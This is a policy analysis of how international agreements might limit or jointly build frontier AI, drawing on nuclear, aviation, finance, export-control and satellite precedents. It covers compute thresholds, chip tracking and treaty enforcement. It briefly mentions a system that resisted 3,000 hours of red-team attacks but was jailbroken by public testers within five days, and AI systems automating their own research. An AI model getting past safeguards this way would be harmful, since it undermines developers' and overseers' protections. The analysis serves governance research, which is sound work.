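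A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because neither government wanted it enough. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. American officials wanted atomic weapons to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium, but they tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

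Besides hidden training runs, Zaidi and Dafoe list reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, while companies build most frontier AI. A country also gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has identified a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

### Technology in return for inspection

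In December 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered countries a useful part of nuclear technology through a new international agency, whereas Baruch had asked them to give up the dangerous part. According to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, it took four years of negotiation to establish the agency. Its treaty, the Statute, needed 18 ratifications, and at least three had to come from the group of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so in principle the agency could have started without either superpower.

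David Fischer, who worked on the IAEA's preparatory commission, wrote that in 1957 and for several years afterwards the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The United States was already sending nuclear material abroad under bilateral agreements that included its own safeguards. The IAEA later took over much of the checking, and Strong describes it as becoming, in practice, an inspector for such agreements.

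The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set the general rule when it took effect in March 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

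States had several reasons to comply. Many didn't want a bomb, and feared that building one would lead their neighbours to do the same. Others wanted reactors, and in 1978 Congress made full safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. American allies also risked losing military protection. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which relied on American troops, not to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for weapons, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

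The supply of AI chips could provide even more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A country can also lose access to a model quickly, as the June suspension showed, whereas it keeps a reactor even after a dispute with the seller.

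The NPT is also a poor model for frontier AI because its inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and the countries that already had them kept building more. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. A similar arrangement for AI could stop new countries from reaching the frontier while American and Chinese companies kept racing.

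Inspectors can also miss what a country doesn't declare. Iraq accepted safeguards on its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement giving inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with undeclared data centres.

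### What happens to a safeguards finding

On paper, the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors a direct route to the Security Council:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, which has 35 member countries with one vote each, decides by simple majority whether the country has broken its obligations.
3. The Board tells the country to fix the problem and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
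4. If the country doesn't fix it in a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The members can also suspend a persistent violator's rights in the Agency.
5. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

By 2022 the IAEA had found non-compliance in six cases, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). One of them was Iran, whose more recent case shows how much discretion governments have at each step.

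Inspectors had spent years asking about uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025, after a critical report from the Agency, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

The Board still hadn't reported the finding to the UN Security Council. The Statute requires a report, but *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the finding, the demand for correction and the report can come together or in sequence. It took another 15 months for the Board to vote to send the report, which it did on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

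By then the inspectors knew less than before the bombing, because Iran had not let them back into the damaged sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the attacks. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's measure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so the stock would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but doesn't know how much has survived in total.

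The Security Council had also become an obstacle. On 17 September, eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that 11 of the 15 members voted in favour. Russia and China say the UN sanctions expired in October 2025, while Britain, France and Germany say they restored the sanctions. The sanctions committee has no chair and can't work. The Council had met by 27 October to discuss the Board's report, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

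The same procedure had put pressure on Iran twenty years earlier. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the majority to report Iran to the Security Council, which unanimously imposed sanctions that December. The Statute was the same both times, but Russia and China had since changed their minds about punishing Iran.

Good inspectors at a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency can give governments facts to act on even when a veto blocks the UN Security Council. But a similar agency for AI would face a veto sooner, because the leading developers are all American or Chinese and both countries have veto power.

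### Air safety and access to American airports

In November 1944 the United States brought more than 50 governments to Chicago to write rules for civil aviation. They couldn't agree on who would fly which routes and left much of that to later bilateral deals. But they made quick progress on technical matters, and 52 states signed a convention within six weeks. It took effect in April 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Soviet Union stayed away and joined only in 1970.

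The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards in areas such as pilot licensing, aircraft safety and air traffic control. Members have to accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if the issuing country meets the minimum standards. If a member can't follow a standard, it has to tell ICAO how its own practice differs. This keeps countries with weaker systems in the organisation while warning other members where they fall short.

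The strongest enforcement of ICAO's standards came from the United States, nearly half a century after the conference. A Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, and two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating other countries' safety oversight. The FAA examines each country's regulator, not each airline. Countries that meet ICAO's standards get Category 1, and those that don't get Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't use their own flight codes to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

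The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexico changed its aviation law, dealt with the FAA's findings and regained Category 1 in September 2023. The FAA has no legal authority over Mexico's regulator, but Mexican airlines wanted to grow in the American market. ICAO started its own compulsory audits in 1999, seven years after the American ratings began, so here too a national practice came before the international one.

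Aviation safety regulation may be the most useful precedent for AI testing. An international body could agree on the tests, and the United States could give countries whose regulators apply them better access to chips or models. The comparison is weaker on timescales and measurement. Aircraft designs last for decades and crashes are hard to hide, so regulators have had a century of public failures to learn from. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before anyone knows which of its failures matter.

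The system also depends on trust in the leading regulator. Many countries had relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the United States did. European officials then reviewed it themselves and cleared it two months after the FAA did. Foreign governments relying on American tests of AI models would need a similar ability to check for themselves.

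### Financial rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no legal authority over any bank. The central-bank governors of a group of rich countries set it up in late 1974, after a failed German bank left foreign banks with losses. Its best-known rule, agreed in 1988, requires large international banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. This money, called capital, must equal at least 8% of a bank's assets after adjusting for risk. A bank needs $8 million of capital for an ordinary $100 million company loan, which counts in full, but only $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, which count for half.

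American pressure helped to produce that agreement. After Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks feared losing business to foreign rivals that held less. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard. They supervised New York and London, so foreign banks faced the prospect of rules written without them, and the other members reached a deal within the year. More than 100 countries eventually adopted versions of it, including many that had no seat on the committee.

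A bank can meet a capital ratio without being safe. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got approval to use newer Basel rules in mid-2007 and raised its dividend because it appeared to have spare capital. That September, customers were queuing to withdraw their money. The rules measured the riskiness of the bank's loans, but its immediate problem was that it couldn't renew its short-term borrowing. An AI limit based on training compute could fail similarly if developers improved their models by other means.

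The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses market access as leverage more openly. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it published 40 recommendations the next year. The recommendations aren't a treaty, but members review each other's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then charge more for dealings with a listed country, ask more questions or stay away. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that being on one of these lists, the "grey list", cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

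American law makes the threat stronger. Since 2001 the Treasury has been able to label a foreign bank a money-laundering concern and cut it off from American banks. In 2005 it proposed cutting off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau with North Korean customers, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money before any ban took effect.

FATF works less well on countries with little left to lose, such as Iran and North Korea, which have spent years on its blacklist. It is also reluctant to list powerful countries. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. A similar list of countries that don't test their AI models might influence a government that wants foreign investment in data centres, but it would have much less effect on China.

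### COCOM and the limits of denial

The United States and its West European allies formed COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in November 1949, and it was working within weeks. It had no treaty, met in Paris and kept its discussions secret. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial products that they wouldn't sell to the Soviet bloc, and exceptions needed every member's consent. Each government enforced the lists through its own law.

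The United States could ask for this because it was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery and defence. A 1951 law allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods. That pressure weakened as Europe recovered. Members shortened the lists in 1954, and in 1957 Britain stopped applying the group's stricter rules for China.

In 1982 the Reagan administration went further than its allies wanted and barred foreign companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and other European governments told their companies to honour their contracts anyway, and Washington withdrew the ban within five months. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress banned imports from both companies, and Japan tightened its export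 controls.

COCOM outlasted the Soviet Union, ending in March 1994. Historians disagree about how much it slowed Soviet technology, partly because Soviet industry had many other problems. COCOM remains the closest precedent for allied controls on AI chips. But it is a poor guide to getting a rival to slow down voluntarily, because it never tried to make the Soviet Union adopt safer practices and its members offered Moscow nothing for doing so. A finished AI model is also easier to leak than machinery.

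### Intelsat and the falling American share

In August 1962 Congress authorised a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States in a global satellite system. Two years later the United States and its partners signed temporary agreements to create Intelsat, through which they would own the satellites jointly. They agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, when they would know more about the business. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit by April 1965.

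Intelsat's members invested in proportion to their expected use and voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the US member, began with 61%. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone. As more countries joined, the original members gave up as much as 17% of their shares to make room. That could reduce Comsat's share to just over 50% (61 × 0.83), but no further under the temporary terms.

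Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They tied members' shares more closely to actual use and capped any one member's vote at 40%. By the 1980s, Comsat, the US signatory, held about a quarter of the shares. The United States had accepted a smaller role in a network that was becoming more useful to it as it connected more people abroad.

Countries joined Intelsat because the United States had the best satellites and rockets, and sharing them was much cheaper than building a separate system. Washington also used its control over launches to protect Intelsat from competition. When France and West Germany wanted an American launch for their Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. Both countries accepted, but this strengthened the case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Chip export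 controls give China a similar incentive to develop its own chips.

A joint AI project could copy Intelsat's temporary agreements, which let members begin with a dominant American share and reduce it later. The incentive to share would be harder to copy, because a satellite network gains value when another country joins and can receive calls, while a frontier model works without foreign owners. The Soviet bloc also stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival organisation in 1971. That did little harm to Intelsat, but a rival AI project could restart the race.

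### A laboratory without an American seat

CERN, near Geneva, shows that European countries could build an important research laboratory without the United States as a member. The American physicist Isidor Rabi made the main US contribution by persuading a UNESCO conference in June 1950 to support regional research laboratories. Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, it took effect the following year, and the first accelerator started running in 1957.

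Each CERN member has one vote, and richer members pay more. Members have a reason to keep paying, because none could easily afford the particle accelerators alone and their scientists would lose access if they left. The United States became an observer in 1997, when it agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider.

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. That made cooperation much easier because governments didn't have to worry that a partner would secretly turn discoveries into weapons or keep the profits. Frontier AI has great military and commercial value, and publishing a dangerous model's weights would make the model available to everyone. CERN is therefore a better precedent for a shared laboratory studying AI safety, which could publish most of its work, than for one building the most capable models.

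### Are non-binding rules enough?

| Model | Function | Why states went along | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Inspection and international ownership | The Soviet Union didn't | Failed after six months of talks |
| IAEA and NPT | Inspection | Reactors, security guarantees, fear of neighbours' bombs | 16 years from speech to treaty |
| ICAO and FAA ratings | Standards | Access to foreign airports | Under 3 years to create ICAO, another 45 to the ratings |
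| Basel Committee | Standards | Access to major banking markets | 14 years to the first capital rule |
| FATF | Standards and public lists | Cheaper, easier access to finance | 1 year to its rules, 11 to its first blacklist |
| COCOM | Denial | American aid and a shared enemy | Weeks |
| Intelsat | Joint building | Cheaper satellites and American rockets | 2 years to temporary terms, more than 8 to permanent ones |
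| CERN | Joint building | Machines that no member could easily afford | 4 years to found, 3 more to its first accelerator |

The financial bodies and the FAA's ratings support the claim that a non-binding rule can work when a leading state controls access to something valuable. They also suggest that such a rule works only if the other country wants access more than it dislikes the rule, has no other supplier, and can be checked for compliance. Mexico met all three conditions in 2021. North Korea doesn't meet the first, and Europe gradually stopped meeting the second for rockets.

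The conditions may hold for many countries that buy American chips and models. A government that wants a large data centre would probably accept common tests and incident reports even without a treaty, as long as the terms stayed predictable. The conditions may not hold for China, which has its own frontier developers. It is also harder to prove compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development than compliance with a test.

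Control over access also does nothing to restrain the country that has it, and a pacing agreement would have to bind American developers too. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest mark for transparency about who owns American companies. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list.

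## How would an agreement to slow or limit frontier AI work?

No government has negotiated an agreement to limit frontier AI, but several researchers have worked out what one might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They want the United States and China to lead a halt, which could last decades, in progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). The draft defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

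Two earlier plans are milder. Belfield (2024) described how frontier development could continue under inspection. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a bargain in which the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips from countries that refuse to do the same. All three plans rely mainly on controlling access to chips.

### What would it limit?

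Ideally, an agreement would limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use, so Belfield and Scher et al. both start with compute.

Belfield's national rules would apply to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the level in American reporting rules when he wrote. Crossing that line would bring extra scrutiny, and regulators might eventually have to approve each run. The draft treaty bans runs a hundred times smaller:

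| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place or network | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

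GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute to train as the draft would allow. People could keep using it and other existing models. Between 50 and 100 models were over the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded, but the stricter limit on further training would stop developers from improving those models much.

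The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. In practice, an H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second when training a model, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take 1,000 chips about a month and 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and spend less time idle. On either estimate, a group with 16 unmonitored chips would struggle to train a banned model before somebody noticed or the chips became obsolete.

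Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit, but it is far stricter than the American chip rule of November 2026, which applies from roughly 750 H100s.

### Why does a fixed limit weaken?

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year, by a factor of three according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model trained at the limit two years from now would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today. To stop capabilities from rising, the parties would have to cut the training limit over those two years from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the chip limit from 16 to fewer than two.

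Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. The draft treaty also allows this, and its director-general could make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last up to 30 days without the members' approval. But repeatedly lowering the limit would eventually bring ordinary home computers under the treaty.

The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress. They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models,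 cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

Compute limits are especially bad at restraining recursive self-improvement. They restrict the size of each training run, but developers could still run thousands of copies of a finished model as researchers. Those copies could search for better algorithms and test them in runs too small to need approval. A new model trained with those algorithms could be much more capable without exceeding the limit.

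Some of the checks on data centres would also fail to detect automated AI research. Training needs faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require cables that are too slow for training. Automated researchers could still write code and analyse results there, because they are finished models. The draft agreement would ban much of their work, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from ordinary programming.

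Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how people use existing models is much harder than detecting the training of new ones. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing ASI much. That is a risky assumption now that Anthropic has reported, in 2026, that Claude writes most of the company's code and greatly speeds up small training runs. A rule on use, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one, addresses RSI more directly than a limit on FLOP.

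### Who would report, and to whom?

Belfield's proposal starts with reports to national governments. Developers would announce frontier training runs in advance, explain how they protect their models from theft, and share safety test results. Data centre owners would report large facilities and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Over time, governments could require independent risk assessments and refuse to let developers release models that fail their tests.

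An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries follow them. It could begin by comparing companies' published promises with what they do, and later monitor data centres remotely and inspect them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield wants the agency to make frontier development safe rather than prevent it, so it could enforce a limit only if members first agreed on one.

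A government could send the agency false or incomplete figures. *Keep the Future Human* proposes making this harder by having those responsible for AI hardware report to both the agency and their own government. Eventually, the hardware would send usage data directly to both the agency and those responsible for the hardware.

The draft treaty would require more. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. For a training run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see all the code and data beforehand. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site.

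Requiring approval from both governments would reassure them, but it would also let either one block a French or Indian company's training run. Companies would have to show their methods to officials from a rival country. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data, but they could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

### How would inspectors find chips and check their use?

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would build on export controls in four phases:

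1. Each advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. Each company is responsible for a chip until it records the next holder. Auditors visit random suppliers and data centres to look for missing chips.
3. New chips include security features, which could verify their location, limit how many can work together, or require regular permission to keep running.
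4. Members stop supplying advanced chips to countries that don't take part in the International AI Agency.

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre and back, so a chip that answers within that time must be within 1,000 km of the sender. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

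Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. They could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun some of its declared work and compare the results. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check adequately. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing on-chip monitoring that could resist a capable government would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would probably have to stay on site.

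Hidden research would be harder to find than hidden chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview those researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods might expose a large secret programme, but they could easily miss a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers, and would reveal little about research that AI systems do themselves.

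### Could a country hide a data centre?

A secret site has to be large enough to train a dangerous model quickly and small enough to escape detection. The table combines the H100 speed used above with estimates by Scher and colleagues of how easy sites are to find.

| Chips at the site | Chance of finding it | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 7 hours | 1 month |
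| 10,000 | Probably high | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 8 years |
| 16 | Low | 5 years | 500 years |

A training run slightly over the draft's limit would be easy to hide, but it would produce a model less capable than many that already exist. A developer could train a much stronger model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but doing so within a year would require a site with at least 8,000 chips, which intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding.

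Better algorithms would undermine this protection. If they made training three times more efficient each year, then after two years a secret site with 1,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in under 11 months instead of eight years. Chip inspections would therefore become much less useful if the research ban failed.

Military data centres are another weak point. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated checks there. Few governments would sign without such an exception, but a military site would also be an obvious place to cheat.

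### What would follow a breach?

Under O'Keefe's plan, a country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to frontier chips and software. Belfield thinks withholding new chips would work because older ones soon fall behind. That threat would be weaker under the draft treaty because it bans research on better AI chips, so a country's existing chips would stay competitive for longer.

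The draft also allows much harsher penalties. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, could order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including in countries that never signed.

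However, the council can order an inspection or rule on a breach only if all its members agree. If the United States suspected a secret site in China, China could veto the inspection. The United States could do the same, so the council would repeat the main weakness of the UN Security Council.

The draft lets any country act on its own intelligence and use force against an imminent threat without the council's approval. The council reviews the action only afterwards. It would probably never penalize an American or Chinese attack, because the attacker could veto the penalty. In practice, the two governments would keep the agreement because each preferred it to a race and feared that cheating would restart one. Other countries would have to comply because Washington and Beijing could punish them.

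A country that openly broke the agreement could also finish a large training run before any penalty took effect. If all the American chips that Epoch AI counted in October 2025 could work on one run, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. Scher and colleagues considered closing chip factories and destroying existing chips, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a breach. They decided against it because those chips also run useful AI services.

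### When would the limits end?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight sets of existing treaties, including nuclear, naval and environmental ones. The treaties have rules for countries that want to leave, but none describes the conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Finke also rated seven conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by their accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if meeting it shows that the danger has fallen, and verifiable if the parties can agree on whether it has been met.

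| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
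| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers invited anyone to try, several people succeeded within five days. Whether the system passed would have depended on who tested it and for how long.

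If the limits were to be lifted after a period without incidents, people would argue over which incidents to blame on AI. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately, and a few years without incidents from weaker models wouldn't show that stronger ones were safe.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

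The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits only after several years of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want experts to agree that the methods would work on ASI. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Members could still attack it after it left if it tried to build ASI.

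Governments would find Finke's version much easier to sign. But a government that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Its companies could spend the final year buying chips and planning training runs. The draft treaty avoids this by attaching severe consequences to leaving, which also gives governments a strong reason not to join.

### Could a coalition slow down without China?

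O'Keefe's plan starts with the United States and its democratic allies, and Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would probably exclude China too. Whether such a coalition could slow down safely depends on how large its lead is and how quickly others catch up.

If the coalition is *L* months ahead and stops completely while outsiders continue at a fraction *v* of their normal speed, its lead lasts *L*/*v* months. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, citing a 2026 estimate. This measures how far Chinese models trail American ones in capability, not the difference in chips or how quickly China could move if its government made catching up a national priority.

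| Outsiders' speed (*v*) | How long a seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Normal (1) | 7 months |
| Half (0.5) | 14 months |
| A quarter (0.25) | 28 months |

To gain the year that Amodei hopes for, the coalition would have to hold China to about 58% of its normal speed, or to about 29% to gain two years. The coalition could also slow down instead of stopping. If China moved at half its normal speed and the coalition at a quarter of its own, the coalition's lead would last 28 months and its models would arrive 21 months later than otherwise, seven months more delay than a complete stop would give. If China kept its normal speed, slowing down would gain no more time than stopping.

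Chip controls would reduce *v*, and so would the lack of new American models to copy. But Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, so the lack of new ones might do little to extend the seven months. After catching up, China could find it much harder to pull ahead.

An agreement that included China would have much more time before a country outside it caught up. Scher and colleagues think the next country would need a couple of years to match the United States and China. If members halved that country's speed by withholding chips, it would need about four years.

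O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed out of the agreement. Without China, the allies could probably slow frontier development by only a few months unless the chip controls worked very well.

### What would countries give up?

A long halt would delay whatever better models might do for medicine, science and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept that delay, along with losses for investors and the end of the American lead. Their draft agreement would preserve some of the benefits by letting people use existing models and allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

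Supporters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting the drawbacks of slowing or limiting AI. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

But the case for a halt also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If ten years of safety research cut a 10% risk to 5%, the delay would be easy to defend. If researchers need frontier models to make progress, the same ten years might cut the risk only to 9%. The survey doesn't show which is more likely.

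Poorer countries might object that they would give up future benefits to reduce a danger that richer countries created. O'Keefe proposes sharing the gains from safe AI with them, through money or cheap access to models or computing capacity. He warns that a country might accept chips and model files and then leave the agreement. Access to a model on someone else's servers is safer to offer because the provider can withdraw it. But the June suspension gave foreign governments good reason to dislike that arrangement.

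### Who would restrain the enforcers?

An agency that registers chips and tracks researchers could help a government control its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think an unregulated race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of ASI. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries. Their argument is persuasive against doing nothing, but less so against Belfield's plan, which requires much less surveillance of individuals.

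Abuse between countries may be harder to prevent. The draft forbids members from using enforcement as an excuse for conquest or regime change, but the United States and China could each veto a ruling against themselves. O'Keefe wants formal procedures that stop the most powerful members from acting alone. Scher and colleagues mention giving American and Chinese officials the power to shut down each other's chips. That would make both governments more careful, but in a crisis either might switch off computers that the other's hospitals rely on.

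Governments might also enforce the limits less strictly on their own AI projects. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. If a military builds its own models, officials would have to enforce the limits against their own defence ministry.

### What would trigger the limits?

Supporters of a limit disagree about when it should begin. A government that doubts the danger will want to wait for clear evidence, such as a model that fails an agreed test. Scher and colleagues think waiting is too risky, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Once a model can automate AI research, an agreement would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones.

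The treaty's proponents admit that governments weren't worried enough to accept it in 2025, so they describe a gradual route that starts with declarations, chip tracking and research on verification. Next, the United States and China would give each other confidential information about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would test the inspection methods before committing to binding limits.

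Governments could prepare to limit AI training without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A chip registry, for example, would help enforce export controls even if governments never limited training, and it would save months if they later decided to. But these preparations wouldn't settle what triggers the limits, and a government could keep taking part while putting off that decision.

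## How would a joint US-led project to build frontier AI work?

Governments could build frontier AI together instead of agreeing to hold their companies back. The main proposals combine the two approaches by also restricting what outsiders may build, because a joint project won't ease a race if its rivals keep training their own models. The proposals differ most on how much say anyone other than the US government would have, and on whether the project should move quickly.

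### An American cluster with allied partners

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". The United States would work with democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands. Participating companies could include Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, the big cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft is too high.

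Belfield compares a joint project to the F-35 fighter jet programme. He prefers this to the common label "CERN for AI" because CERN's discoveries have little military use. One American company leads the F-35 programme, with subcontractors in several allied countries. Partner governments fall into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

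The partnership would grow in five steps:

1. Governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, since companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a large cluster, trains a frontier model on it, tests the model before, during and after training, and gives members access.
3. If the pilot works, members pay for a bigger cluster and a bigger model. They would face this decision every year or two, so nobody has to commit the full cost at the start.
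4. Private and national projects join. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a while only to the partnership.
5. The partnership offers rival countries some reassurance, such as edited risk assessments or even inspections.

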